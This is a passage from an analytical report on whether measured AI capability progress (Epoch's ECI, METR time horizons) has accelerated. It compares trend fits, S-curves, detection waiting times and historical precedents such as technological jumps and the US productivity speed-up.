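| Reasoning split | A separate a + bt for reasoning and other models | May jump, change or both |
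| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one breakpoint if BIC prefers it | Constant, or changes at one date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, depending on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

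Epoch fitted the curves to early data only, then scored their predictions for later models. For the ECI, the first round used data through June 2024, and each later round added one more result. Epoch measured the error at several distances into the future and chose six months as the main one before comparing the curves.

It also prepared the data in four ways, since the choice of models can affect the answer. The first kept only models that set a record when they came out. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third turned the records into a daily series that stays flat until the next record, and the fourth drew straight lines between records. The broad conclusions were the same for all four.

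Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, though not by an overwhelming margin. The jump and steeper slope reported earlier come from this fit. Epoch repeated the ranking with single observations or blocks of data left out, and treated any curve that beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials as a serious rival. Several accelerating curves did well enough on each measure that Epoch declined to name a precise growth rate.

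A single straight line did best on WeirdML. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused on training for these conditions. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the tests could have missed a break. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models on the results. Progress in fields without such checks may not have sped up as much.

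The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight. Epoch chose the categories after seeing that reasoning models had done well. Nobody forecasting in June 2024 could have drawn a separate line for these models, because there were none. Cross-validation hides later data when fitting the slopes, which protects against overfitting them, but it doesn't correct for using that data to choose the categories.

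The label "reasoning model" covers several changes. Around the same time, developers increased the computing a model uses when it answers, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and had models write out intermediate steps. In its September update, Epoch counted every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The evidence for a combined jump and rate change in 2024 is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one of these causes.

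### Breakpoints in METR's data

In its first analysis, Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Other fits to METR's data give earlier dates. When a random fifth of the record-setting models was removed and the line refitted, several thousand times over, the breakpoint ranged from the start of 2023 to mid-May 2024 (5th to 95th percentile). About 70% of the breakpoints fell between late February and mid-May 2024, with a long tail of earlier ones. Leaving models out shows how much the date depends on particular results, but it doesn't account for errors in the horizons themselves or the possibility that there was no sudden break.

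Korenblit fitted a broken line with Bayesian methods and also placed the bend in early 2024, but found a far larger change than Epoch's 40%, with the slope rising from 0.41 to 3.14. Even so, the broken line received only 64% of the weight, against 36% for a straight line, which Korenblit called a lean rather than a clear win.

The tasks are one reason for caution about the supposed break. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Frontier models were in this range at the time of the supposed break, with horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about 22 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) thought that letting AI difficulty differ from human time was relatively unlikely to move its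 results outside their error ranges. But the note concerned the horizons of individual models, and small errors in several of them could still move a breakpoint.

A test can find a significant break even when the trend changed gradually. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* proves that, given enough data, the standard break test will also reject a single line when the true trend is a smooth upward curve such as a quadratic, because two straight pieces fit the curve better than one. Epoch's first study compared a hinge only with a straight line, so it could not distinguish a sudden speed-up from a gradual one, and its April report still did not rule out several smooth curves.

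The choice of trend makes a large difference to forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted straight, quadratic, power-law and levelling-off trends to METR's results and found that all four fit equally well. For the date when AI can complete tasks worth 125 years of human work, the 95% interval was June 2031 to October 2033 with the straight trend and July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic.

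### S-curves that level off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) proposed that progress on METR's measure may be about to flatten. They fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. An S-curve starts almost exponentially, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off towards a ceiling. They estimated that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

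The curve passed much closer to the points than METR's exponential did, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues had fitted the curve to minimise the error in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Measured in minutes, a half-hour error on GPT-5 matters far more than a tenfold error on GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds. Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't fair, and they offer the curve as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

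Results from later models can still test the S-curve. A symmetrical S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection. METR originally estimated time horizons of about 91 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. An inflection between those two releases implies a ceiling of about three to four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the dataset, and METR (2026) estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. That estimate is above the ceiling, but its 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so this one model can't rule out the S-curve.

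The ECI provides an indirect check. Ho and colleagues derived a formula for converting their ability scores into time horizons. It puts the ceiling at an ECI of about 150 to 153 and gives Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, a horizon of about 21 hours. This extrapolates well beyond the models used to calibrate the formula, but Claude Fable 5's score is well above the ceiling.

A single S-curve with its inflection in 2025 also looks wrong because growth has not slowed as it would predict. On a logarithmic scale, an S-curve in minutes has lost half its original growth rate by the time it reaches the inflection, and it keeps slowing afterward. The ECI closely tracks the logarithm of the horizon, so if progress followed this curve, the ECI should have slowed noticeably after June 2025. Instead, the frontier gained about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.

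Ge and colleagues also built a model with two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted weights, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The two parts multiply, so their contributions add up only on a logarithmic scale. The fitted inflection date is 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This version is much harder to refute because it agrees with METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens only afterwards. The ECI results since then show no flattening, with GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's trend in September and Claude Fable 5.2 above it in November. But these are only two models over a few months, and ECI is a different measure.

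Their mathematical argument for multiplying S-curves uses a simplified model that can't produce the acceleration Epoch found in METR's data on a logarithmic scale. The model's growth rate on that scale starts high and drops a step each time one of the curves passes its inflection point, so it never increases. The fitted model can produce acceleration because its reasoning factor stays at 1 until reasoning models exist and then climbs.

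They add that a new breakthrough as large as reasoning would restart growth. This is reasonable, but it makes the general hypothesis difficult to test, because if progress continues, a defender can add another S-curve for whatever came next. To make a forecast that could fail, a defender must fix the number of curves and their dates in advance.

### How one set of points fits all three

Suppose the frontier is rising by 8 points a year when a new training method arrives. The method eventually adds 16 points, following an S-curve centred on the end of the first year. The frontier is 2 points above its old trend line after six months, 8 after twelve months, and 14 after eighteen months. After two years the gap is nearly 16 points, and it stays there.

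An analyst who sees only months 6 to 18 will measure a gain of 20 points in a year and report that the rate has risen two and a half times. Someone looking back after ten years will see a one-time jump of 16 points. Both are describing the same S-curve, and both are correct for the period they could see. A very short S-curve is effectively a sudden jump, while any S-curve that has not begun to level off looks like a lasting rate change.

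When a new model comes out only every month or two and each score has an error of a few points, there isn't enough data to show the gentle curvature at the start of an S-curve. More results from the steep middle wouldn't help much either, because the curve is nearly straight there.

The data can set a minimum size for a one-time jump. On Epoch's trend lines, reasoning models were about 20 points above the extended non-reasoning trend by September 2026, two years after the first reasoning model. If their advantage follows an S-curve that will level off, the total gain must be at least that large, which equals about three years of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

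## How long must one wait before a change can be recognised?

The newest scores in a series are the hardest to interpret because few scores follow a recent breakpoint, so each one can have a large effect on the fitted slope. If three models come out three months apart, the slope is the last score minus the first, divided by half a year. An error of 2 points in the newest score then changes the estimated rate by 4 points a year. With five models spread evenly over a full year, the same error changes it by 1.6 points a year.

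### The precision of a new slope

The standard error of a slope measures how far the estimate typically strays from the true rate because of random errors in the scores:

standard error = s / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here *s* is the typical error in a single score, tᵢ is the date of release *i* in years, and t̄ is the average date. Suppose a new record arrives every three months and each score has an independent error of about 2 points. This pace is realistic, since Epoch AI's first analysis of the 2024 speed-up contained 17 records in four years.

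Six months after a change, there are three releases, at 0, 0.25 and 0.5 years. Their squared distances from the average date add up to 0.125, so the standard error is 2/√0.125, or about 5.7 points a year. After twelve months, there are five releases, the sum is 0.625, and the standard error falls to about 2.5. It falls this quickly because later releases add scores and also lengthen the period they cover.

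In the earlier example, the rate either stayed at 15 points a year or doubled to 30. After six months, the gap between those rates is about 2.7 standard errors. An analyst who picks whichever rate is closer to the estimate, with 22.5 as the dividing line, will be wrong about 9% of the time. After twelve months, the gap is almost six standard errors, and mistakes are very rare.

Most real changes are smaller than a doubling. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out waiting times for measurements such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation. To have a 90% chance of finding a trend at the usual 5% level, they require it to be 3.3 times its standard error. Applied to quarterly releases with 2-point errors, their rule gives these waits:

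| Change in rate (points a year) | Releases needed | Months after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 30 | 4 | 9 |
| 15 to 22.5 | 6 | 15 |
| 15 to 20 | 7 | 18 |
| 15 to 18 | 10 | 27 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the old rate, the date of the change and the size of the errors are known. An analyst who had to estimate the size of the errors from three releases alone could conclude almost nothing about the slope, because its 95% interval would extend about 72 points a year in either direction. If the errors were 3 points, which is closer to what Epoch's range for the next record implies, the wait to recognise a doubled rate would rise from nine months to twelve.

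In the speed-up dated to 2024, the rate rose by about 7 points a year. According to the table, a change of that size should take about 15 months to recognise. Epoch's data ran for 20 months past the fitted breakpoint, yet the bent line still scored only modestly better than a straight one on Epoch's criterion.

### Jumps, shared errors and uncertain dates

The table also allows for a jump at the breakpoint, because it uses only the new releases and lets their line start at any height. Requiring the new line to start where the old one ends would rule out a jump and reduce the slope's standard error after six months from 5.7 to 3.6. But if progress jumped by 5 points and then continued at 15 points a year, the estimated rate after six months would be 27 points a year, nearly double the true rate. After a year, the estimate would still be almost 22.

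Weatherhead and colleagues found a similar delay when an instrument changes halfway through a series and nobody knows how much the change shifted the readings. The standard error of the estimated trend doubles, and detecting the trend requires a record about 50% longer. Leaving the shift out of the model is worse, because it biases the estimated trend.

The effect of correlated errors depends on the length of the series. Suppose the correlation between the error in one release and the error in the next is 0.5, perhaps because the models share a base. After six months the standard error of the slope is 4.9, a little smaller than with independent errors, because a shared error lifts all three scores together. This changes the level rather than the slope, and it looks like a jump. After two years the standard error of the slope is about a third larger than with independent errors, and in a long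 series it is 1.73 times as large. Ignoring the correlation leads people to announce changes too early. In one example from Weatherhead and colleagues, finding a trend takes 16 years if monthly errors are independent and 23 if their correlation is 0.5.

The fitted slope also depends on the assumed date of the breakpoint. If the rate doubled three months later than the analyst assumes, the first six months after the assumed date contain three months at each rate. The fitted slope is then 22.5, halfway between no change and a doubling.

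People often choose the start date of a trend by looking at the chart. Percival and Rothrock (2003), in *"Eyeballing" Trends in Climate Time Series*, measured how this affects a standard significance test. They used 177 yearly values of a winter index of air pressure over the North Atlantic, which appeared to climb from 1969 onwards. A line fitted from that year had a slope significantly above zero. Percival and Rothrock then generated 100,000 random series with no trend and fitted lines to the last 10 years, the last 11, and so on up to 50. In 38% of the series, at least one line was significant at the 5% level. Adding correlation so weak that a standard check would usually miss it raised the figure to between 49% and 59%. Even with independent errors, each line had to be tested at the 0.4% level to bring the rate of false alarms back to 5%. The rise in the pressure index was not significant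 at that level.

### Simulated accelerations

For AI, the most direct evidence on waiting times comes from simulations by Ho and colleagues. They simulated models whose abilities rise at a constant rate until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and at a faster constant rate afterwards. A typical simulation had 600 models over ten years, with random errors of 0.05 of their ability units (about 1.2 ECI points). They also simulated 30 benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty, tested each model on a random quarter of them, and discarded scores too close to 0% or 100%.

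The detection program received only the remaining scores. It reconstructed the models' abilities from them, fitted a line with one breakpoint, mainly to the frontier models, and compared the slopes on either side. If the later slope was steeper by a large enough factor, the program reported an acceleration. In Ho and colleagues' illustrated example, the rate doubled and the program detected the change about three months later.

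Three months is much shorter than the nine in the table, and the amount of data probably explains most of the difference. The simulation has 60 models a year, all scattered around the leading trend, whereas most real models are well behind the frontier. If an analyst could use all 15 models from one quarter, then after three months the slope formula would give a standard error of about 4.3 points per year. Quarterly records with 2-point errors need about eight months to reach the same precision.

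Noise had the largest effect on detection time. When Ho and colleagues raised it from half to four times the baseline, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. They were surprised that the size of the acceleration hardly mattered. A fourfold speed-up took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or eightfold one.

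One possible reason is that the program raises alarms very easily. In simulated series with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If someone believes there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, an alarm raises that chance to only about 40%, even if the program never misses a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging cases that deserve a closer look.

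The simulations also did not include a one-time jump. In the artificial data, either the slope increased or nothing changed, so the experiments measure how well the program separates a faster rate from noise, but not whether it can separate a faster rate from a jump. Fitting a line that can bend but not jump would probably make a jump look like a faster rate at first. Three months after a 5-point jump, with data from only one new release, the line would show a rate of 35 points a year and pass a test for a doubling.

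### Tests for the last few points

Ordinary break tests are of little use at the end of a series. The review *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) notes that the vast majority of them exclude breaks near the beginning or end of the sample. With the common exclusion of 15% at each end, a test on a series of 17 records can't find a breakpoint in the last two or three, which cover the latest six to nine months at one record a quarter.

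*End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2002) develops an alternative test for cases with very few new observations, possibly just one. Chow's test has a version for such cases, but it is valid only if the errors are independent and normally distributed. Andrews instead uses the earlier data to estimate how large the errors usually are.

To test one new score, the analyst fits the trend to the earlier scores and squares the distance between the new score and the line. The analyst then calculates the same quantity for each earlier score, leaving that score out of the fit so that it doesn't pull the line towards itself. If the new squared distance is larger than 95% of the earlier ones, the analyst rejects the assumption that nothing has changed. With three new scores, the analyst compares them with runs of three consecutive earlier scores.

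This method works with almost any distribution of errors, but 17 earlier records are few to compare against. Even if nothing has changed, the newest of 18 records has a 1 in 18 chance (5.6%) of having the largest error. A single new record, however high, therefore can't provide stronger evidence of a change than that unless the analyst also assumes something about the distribution of the errors.

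The test also needs a date fixed beforehand. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) applies it to forecasts around the COVID-19 recession, whose timing was known from other evidence. Without such a date, as when someone tests Claude Fable 5.2 because its score looked high, the task is closer to looking for outliers.

Even a convincing rejection shows only that the newest scores are unusual, and leaves open which path they belong to.

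### What economists learned from revised estimates

Economists have decades of experience with the output gap, a quantity much like the lead over trend. It is the difference between an economy's output and its trend, and central banks use it to judge whether demand is too strong or too weak. In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2001) reconstructed the estimates that eight standard methods would have given in each quarter from the mid-1960s to 1997, using only the data available at the time. They then compared these with estimates made from the full record in 2000.

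The later corrections were about as large as the gaps themselves. For five of the eight methods, the original estimate had the wrong sign more than 40% of the time, placing the economy below trend when later estimates put it above, or the reverse. A straight-line trend fitted to the data available at the bottom of the 1975 recession showed output far below trend, but the same method applied to the full record put it roughly on trend. The errors also persisted, so waiting another quarter or two rarely fixed them.

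Corrections to the published output figures explained only a small part of this. The main cause was that nobody can accurately estimate the most recent part of a trend until later data arrive. Adding inflation as a second source of information did not help, because the larger models had more coefficients to estimate from the same record. Combining the ECI with time horizons or company revenue could cause the same problem.

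Even with regular quarterly data, it can take years before a break can be built into a trend estimate. US output growth slowed after 1973, but Orphanides and van Norden assume that an economist could not reasonably have built the break into the trend until 1977.

In AI, refitting the trend with every new release produces a similar error, because the new line absorbs part of the change the analyst is trying to measure. Suppose 16 quarterly records lie exactly on a line that rises by 15 points a year. The rate then doubles, and a year later the frontier is 15 points above the old line, a lead of twelve months. If the analyst refits one straight line through all 20 records, the line becomes steeper, and the newest model appears to be only about 9 points above it, a lead of a little over six months.

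### Deciding in advance

The remedy is to freeze the old trend and write down what each path predicts before the next scores arrive. For Fable 5.2, the frozen trend could be Epoch's line of 14 points a year. If the model's six-point lead disappears evenly over twelve months, stays the same or grows because the rate has doubled, the frontier would be as follows:

| Frontier score on the ECI | May 2027 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
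|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 175 | 182 | 189 |
| Timing shift | 178 | 182 | 189 |
| One-time jump | 181 | 188 | 195 |
| Doubled rate | 188 | 202 | 216 |

A simple rule puts the cut-offs halfway between the predictions. In November 2027, a frontier below 185 would favour a timing shift, one between 185 and 195 a jump, and one above 195 a rate change. If scores typically differ from their predicted path by 3 points, the error rate would be only about 1% for telling a jump from a doubled rate, but about 16% for telling a timing shift from a jump. In May 2027, the second error rate would be 31%, so a judgement then on whether the lead is temporary would not be much better than a guess.

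Evidence from several dates can be combined. A score of exactly 188 in November 2027 would be about seven times as probable after a jump as after a timing shift. A score of 195 the following May would also be about seven times as probable after a jump, and together the two scores would favour the jump by about 55 to 1. Multiplying the ratios in this way requires independent errors, so two releases built on the same base model should be given less weight.

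The rule must also say which version of the index and which models count. Otherwise, someone who dislikes the answer can change the scale or leave out an inconvenient release. The rule must cover milder changes too. If the rate rose by a third instead of doubling, the frontier would reach about 193 in November 2027 and 202 in May 2028. Both scores fall in the range for a jump, but the distance from the jump path grows from about 5 points to 7. An analyst should therefore record both the score's range and whether the lead is still growing.

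How much evidence to demand before acting depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose *p* is the probability that progress has really accelerated. Acting now is worthwhile if

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of waiting)

where the cost of waiting is what one loses by not responding to a real acceleration. If waiting costs four times as much as a false alarm, a probability of 20% is enough. If a false alarm costs nine times as much as waiting, the threshold is 90%.

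Different responses to the same data can therefore have different thresholds. Repeating a test on a surprising model is easy, so even an alarm that is wrong more than half the time can justify it. Rebuilding a regulatory timetable or a company's investment plan around a faster trend is hard to undo, so it needs stronger evidence. Orphanides and van Norden make a similar point about monetary policy, where a strong response to a mistaken estimate of the output gap can itself destabilise the economy. But the harm from waiting also grows with time. If the rate of progress has doubled and it takes nine months of quarterly releases to confirm the change, the frontier will by then be nine months ahead of the old trend.

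## Did earlier technological speed-ups last?

People who must act before the data are conclusive need an initial estimate of how likely an apparent acceleration is to be real and to last. They can base this estimate on what happened after other measures departed from their past trends. Two sources of evidence are a collection of sudden advances in technologies from pyramids to superconductors, and the faster growth of US labour productivity that began in the 1990s.

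### How AI Impacts measured sudden advances

AI Impacts, a research project that studies the likely course of AI, investigated how often technologies leap ahead of their trends. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and chess programs.

The researchers started from about ninety suggestions. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, these came from acquaintances, questions on Facebook and Quora, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. The project also offered rewards, which Discover magazine put at $50 to $500 for a strong example. The researchers dropped many suggestions because they could find no usable data.

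They expressed each advance as the lead over trend gained in a single step:

size of jump = (new record − last record) / earlier rate − years since last record

The earlier rate is the average between the first and last points of whatever stretch the researchers judged to be the current trend.

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first, found in 1911, worked up to about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero, or K). By 1986 the record was 35 K, an average gain of 0.41 K a year. A ceramic called YBCO then reached 93 K in 1987. At that earlier rate, the extra 58 K would have taken about 141 years. Because it took only one, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* lists it as a 140-year jump.

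Another material soon reached 105 K, 12 K above YBCO. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of only ten years of progress, because YBCO had raised the average rate since 1911 to about 1.2 K a year. At the rate before YBCO, the same increase would have counted as 29 years.

The assumed shape of the trend can matter even more. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But the sizes of the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison fit a hyperbola better, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

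The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, including 39 of at least a century. They judged only 14 of those 39 to be clear departures from an established trend, and traced them to ten events. The other 25 occurred in series too sparse or uneven for a point far from the trend line to be very surprising.

### What followed the jumps

Jumps and changes in the rate of progress often coincided. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* reports that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those 15, such a change coincided with a jump. It concludes that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but notes that this is a quick observation and that nobody measured the changes carefully.

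Part of the overlap comes from the method. AI Impacts generally recognised a new, faster trend only at its third data point, so it compared the earlier points in that trend with the old rate. A large enough increase in the rate would therefore be counted as one or two jumps.

The count also doesn't tell us how long the faster rates lasted. These examples, which are not a representative sample, turned out very differently:

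| Advance | Years ahead of trend | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Over 1,000 | Taller pyramids for about a century, then no taller structure for nearly 4,000 years |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | About 400 | No larger ship for about 40 years, on many measures |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | The cable failed after about a month, and the next working one came in 1866 |
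| Paris Gun (altitude of a projectile), 1918 | 227 | No higher record until the V-2 rocket in 1942 |
| Argon flash (brightness of artificial light), 1943 | About 1,000 | Growth of 90% a year on average for 65 years, up from about 0.5% |
| Fairey Delta 2 (airspeed), 1956 | 19 | Records rose by 129 mph a year, up from 16, in data that end in 1976 |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | 140 | Rapid gains until 1993, then a long halt at ordinary pressure |

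The argon flash is the best example of a lasting rate change, although AI Impacts did not consider the jump itself clear, because the earlier trend had so few data points. The telegraph comes closest to a timing shift, because it stopped working and messages had to go by ship again until 1866. A chart of records would not show this reversal, because a record stands even if the technology behind it stops working.

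For several years, progress in superconductors looked like a rate change. The record temperature at ordinary pressure rose from 35 K in 1986 to about 133 K in 1993, or 14 K a year. At that rate, a room-temperature superconductor would have arrived in about 2004. Instead, the record stood for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. The record was about 232 years ahead of the old trend in 1993 and still about 200 years ahead in 2023. AI Impacts gives a rate of 5.7 K a year for the period after 1986, but that average seems to include a 2015 material that works only under extreme pressure.

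The researchers looked for series with abrupt changes, so their totals can at best give an upper limit on how common jumps are. The search probably also favoured jumps that led to faster progress, because a steep rise after a jump makes a graph look more abrupt and the invention more famous.

### The American productivity speed-up

Labour productivity, the value of output per hour of work, is a useful comparison because economists argued about its trend while the data were still arriving. In the United States it grew quickly from the late 1940s until about 1973 and slowly for the next two decades. Growth picked up again in the mid-1990s, then slowed in the mid-2000s.

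Quarterly figures are too noisy to show such changes promptly. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, put average growth since the war at 2.2% a year, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points from quarter to quarter. Growth in the late 1990s was only about 1.3 points faster than from 1973 to 1995.

Until economists recognised the productivity slowdown of 1973, policymakers kept overestimating how fast the economy could grow without causing inflation. In the 1990s, by contrast, Federal Reserve officials credited new technology with the strong growth and held off raising interest rates, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Is high productivity growth returning* (2025).

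Many economists doubted that the speed-up would last. Plosser (1999) objected that the gains were confined to too few sectors, and questioned the international evidence and the measurement. A year later, Robert Gordon attributed about half of the acceleration to the business cycle. Productivity usually rises in a recovery, so on his account much of the gain would disappear when the boom ended.

By 2001, enough data had accumulated for formal tests. In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) applied tests for breaks at unknown dates to productivity in durable-goods manufacturing. Such tests can date a break after the fact but can't show how long the new rate will last. Evidence from one part of manufacturing also couldn't answer Plosser's objection about breadth.

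Kahn and Rich used a regime-switching model, which assumes that the productivity trend is always in either a fast or a slow state, with a small chance of switching each quarter. Growth theory implies that lasting gains in productivity eventually show up in pay and consumption, so they looked for a trend shared by output, pay and consumption per hour. They treated the business cycle as a separate, temporary component. From productivity data alone, they could not establish that the fast state had returned.

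Using data only up to the second quarter of 1998, the model's estimated probability of being in the fast-growth state was 45%. The estimate rose to 63% a quarter later and passed 90% in early 1999, about three years after average growth had picked up. It was still 97% in mid-2002, after a recession, which counts against the idea that the boom explained most of the gain.

This was not quite a real-time test, because Kahn and Rich used revised data and estimated the model's parameters from the whole period up to 2002, which already included the return of fast growth. Even with that advantage, the model gave several false alarms during recoveries after 1973. In their October 2003 paper, Kahn and Rich reported that the model detected the switch within one quarter, but in another version they reported that it took up to two years.

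The slowdown of the mid-2000s was a better test of Kahn and Rich's model because it came after they had built it. *Drift and Breaks in Labour Productivity*, using data up to 2004, found that productivity growth had levelled off after accelerating in the 1990s. But in November 2006, Kahn and Rich still judged the trend strong "despite recent weak productivity data" in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*. By June 2018, the New York Fed's regular update of the model was titled *Productivity Remains in Decade-Long Growth Slump*. The model was designed to detect such changes early, but it missed this one for at least a year or two.

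The 2003 paper estimated that a fast period lasts 25 years on average. This was little more than the length of the only complete fast period in the data, from the late 1940s to 1973. Even if the estimate were right, a fast period would have a 1% chance of ending each quarter, and so a one-in-three chance of ending within ten years.

### How a decade of faster growth becomes a jump

Suppose output per hour normally grows by 1.5% a year, then grows by 2.8% a year for ten years, and then returns to 1.5%. The extra growth is the 1.3 points that Kahn and Rich reported. After the ten years, output per hour is about 14% above the old trend, and it stays about 14% above.

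| Years since the speed-up began | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour above the old trend | 7% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Lead over trend, in years | 4.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Like the S-curve of a new training method, the episode looks like a change in the growth rate in year five, but like a one-time jump by year 40. An economist who assumed in year five that the faster rate would continue would forecast productivity 37% above the old trend by year 25, instead of 14%.

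Gordon and John Fernald, another productivity economist, later described the American speed-up this way. Businesses reorganised around computers and the internet, and growth slowed once they had made the largest gains. Companies kept the improved methods, so the level of productivity remained higher than it would otherwise have been. Gordon's early doubts that the speed-up would last therefore proved more accurate than his estimate of how much the business cycle had contributed to it.

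### A starting probability for AI

The AI Impacts counts give very different base rates depending on whether we count trends or individual jumps. Of the 20 trends with at least one jump, 14 (70%) had a jump that coincided with a sharp change in the rate of progress. This means that at least 14 of the 88 individual jumps (16%) coincided with such a change.

The choice of starting probability still matters after some evidence has arrived. If new results are seven times as probable under a rate change as under the alternatives, someone who started at 16% should move to 57%, and someone who started at 70% should move to 94%. The history doesn't support a starting figure more exact than this range of 16% to 70%. The upper end is probably too high because of how the researchers chose their cases. A faster rate that lasts for decades must also be less common than one that begins.

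The jumps in the study were also far larger than anything now in dispute for AI. AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. On the ECI, that would be about 140 points, or seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend. Jumps of that size probably occurred often in the 38 trends, but nobody recorded what followed them.

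The frequency of jumps also depends on the kind of measure. Of the 88 jumps, 73 came from 16 measures that each tracked a single product feature, such as a ship's size. Six measures of how well a product did its main job had only two jumps, both of less than a century. A broad index like the ECI is arguably closer to these measures of overall performance. The study's two AI series had no jumps of ten years or more. Chess programs improved so steadily that a result four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, was only a few years ahead of trend.

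The most important difference is that AI systems can help with AI research, whereas a pyramid could not help design the next one. A simple equation shows why this matters. Let *d* be the lead over trend in years, and suppose each year of lead changes the rate of progress by a fraction *f*:

rate of progress = b × (1 + f × d)

The lead then changes at a rate of *f × d* per year, so an initial lead *d₀* becomes *d₀e^(ft)* after *t* years. If *f* is zero, a four-month lead stays at four months, as after a one-time jump. If *f* is −0.5, perhaps because the early gains used up the easiest ideas, the lead shrinks to about ten days in five years and the episode was a timing shift. If *f* is +0.5, because better systems speed up research, the lead grows to about four years over the same period.

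These values are invented, and we can't infer *f* for AI from the earlier cases. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from a low probability of a large jump and finds the arguments for treating advanced AI as an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". But feedback can matter without a large jump, because with a positive *f* even a lead of a few months keeps growing.

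Computers are a partial exception among the earlier technologies, because engineers have long used them to design better computers. They drove much of the productivity speed-up of the 1990s, yet it lasted only about a decade. So a speed-up can end even when the technology behind it helps to improve itself to some extent. But engineers chose the calculations those computers ran, and people still had to come up with the ideas and decide what to test. If AI systems take over much of that work too, the American experience will be a poor guide to how long a speed-up in AI can last.

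## Can the measuring scale or the release calendar create a false change?

A claim that progress has sped up compares a recent gain with an older one. This comparison is valid only if a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale and if the date refers to the same event for every model. If either condition fails, a chart can show a change in the trend even though the actual pace of progress has not changed.

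Suppose a developer releases three models six months apart, and they succeed at 50%, 73% and 88% of the tasks in a benchmark. The first gain is 23 percentage points and the second is 15, so progress seems to be slowing. Converted to odds (successes divided by failures), the same scores are 1, 2.7 and 7.3, so progress seems to be accelerating. The natural logarithms of those odds are about 0, 1 and 2, so progress seems steady on that scale.

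| Unit | First model | Second model | Third model | Progress appears to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 73% | 88% | Slow down |
| Odds | 1.0 | 2.7 | 7.3 | Speed up |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | Hold steady |

A model's lead over the trend also depends on the unit. Relative to a straight line through the first two models' scores, the third model is about two months behind schedule in percentage points, on schedule in log-odds and ten months ahead in odds. Epoch's S-shaped curve makes the ECI a log-odds scale, so these three models' scores would rise at a steady rate on it.

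### Do the ECI and the time horizon have natural units?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal intervals. On a scale with equal intervals, such as Celsius, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same step as going from 20 to 30. Maths test scores lack this property. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but nobody would call them 50% better. Lewis accepts that AI scores put models in roughly the right order, but denies that they show how far apart the models are. A claim about acceleration depends on those distances.

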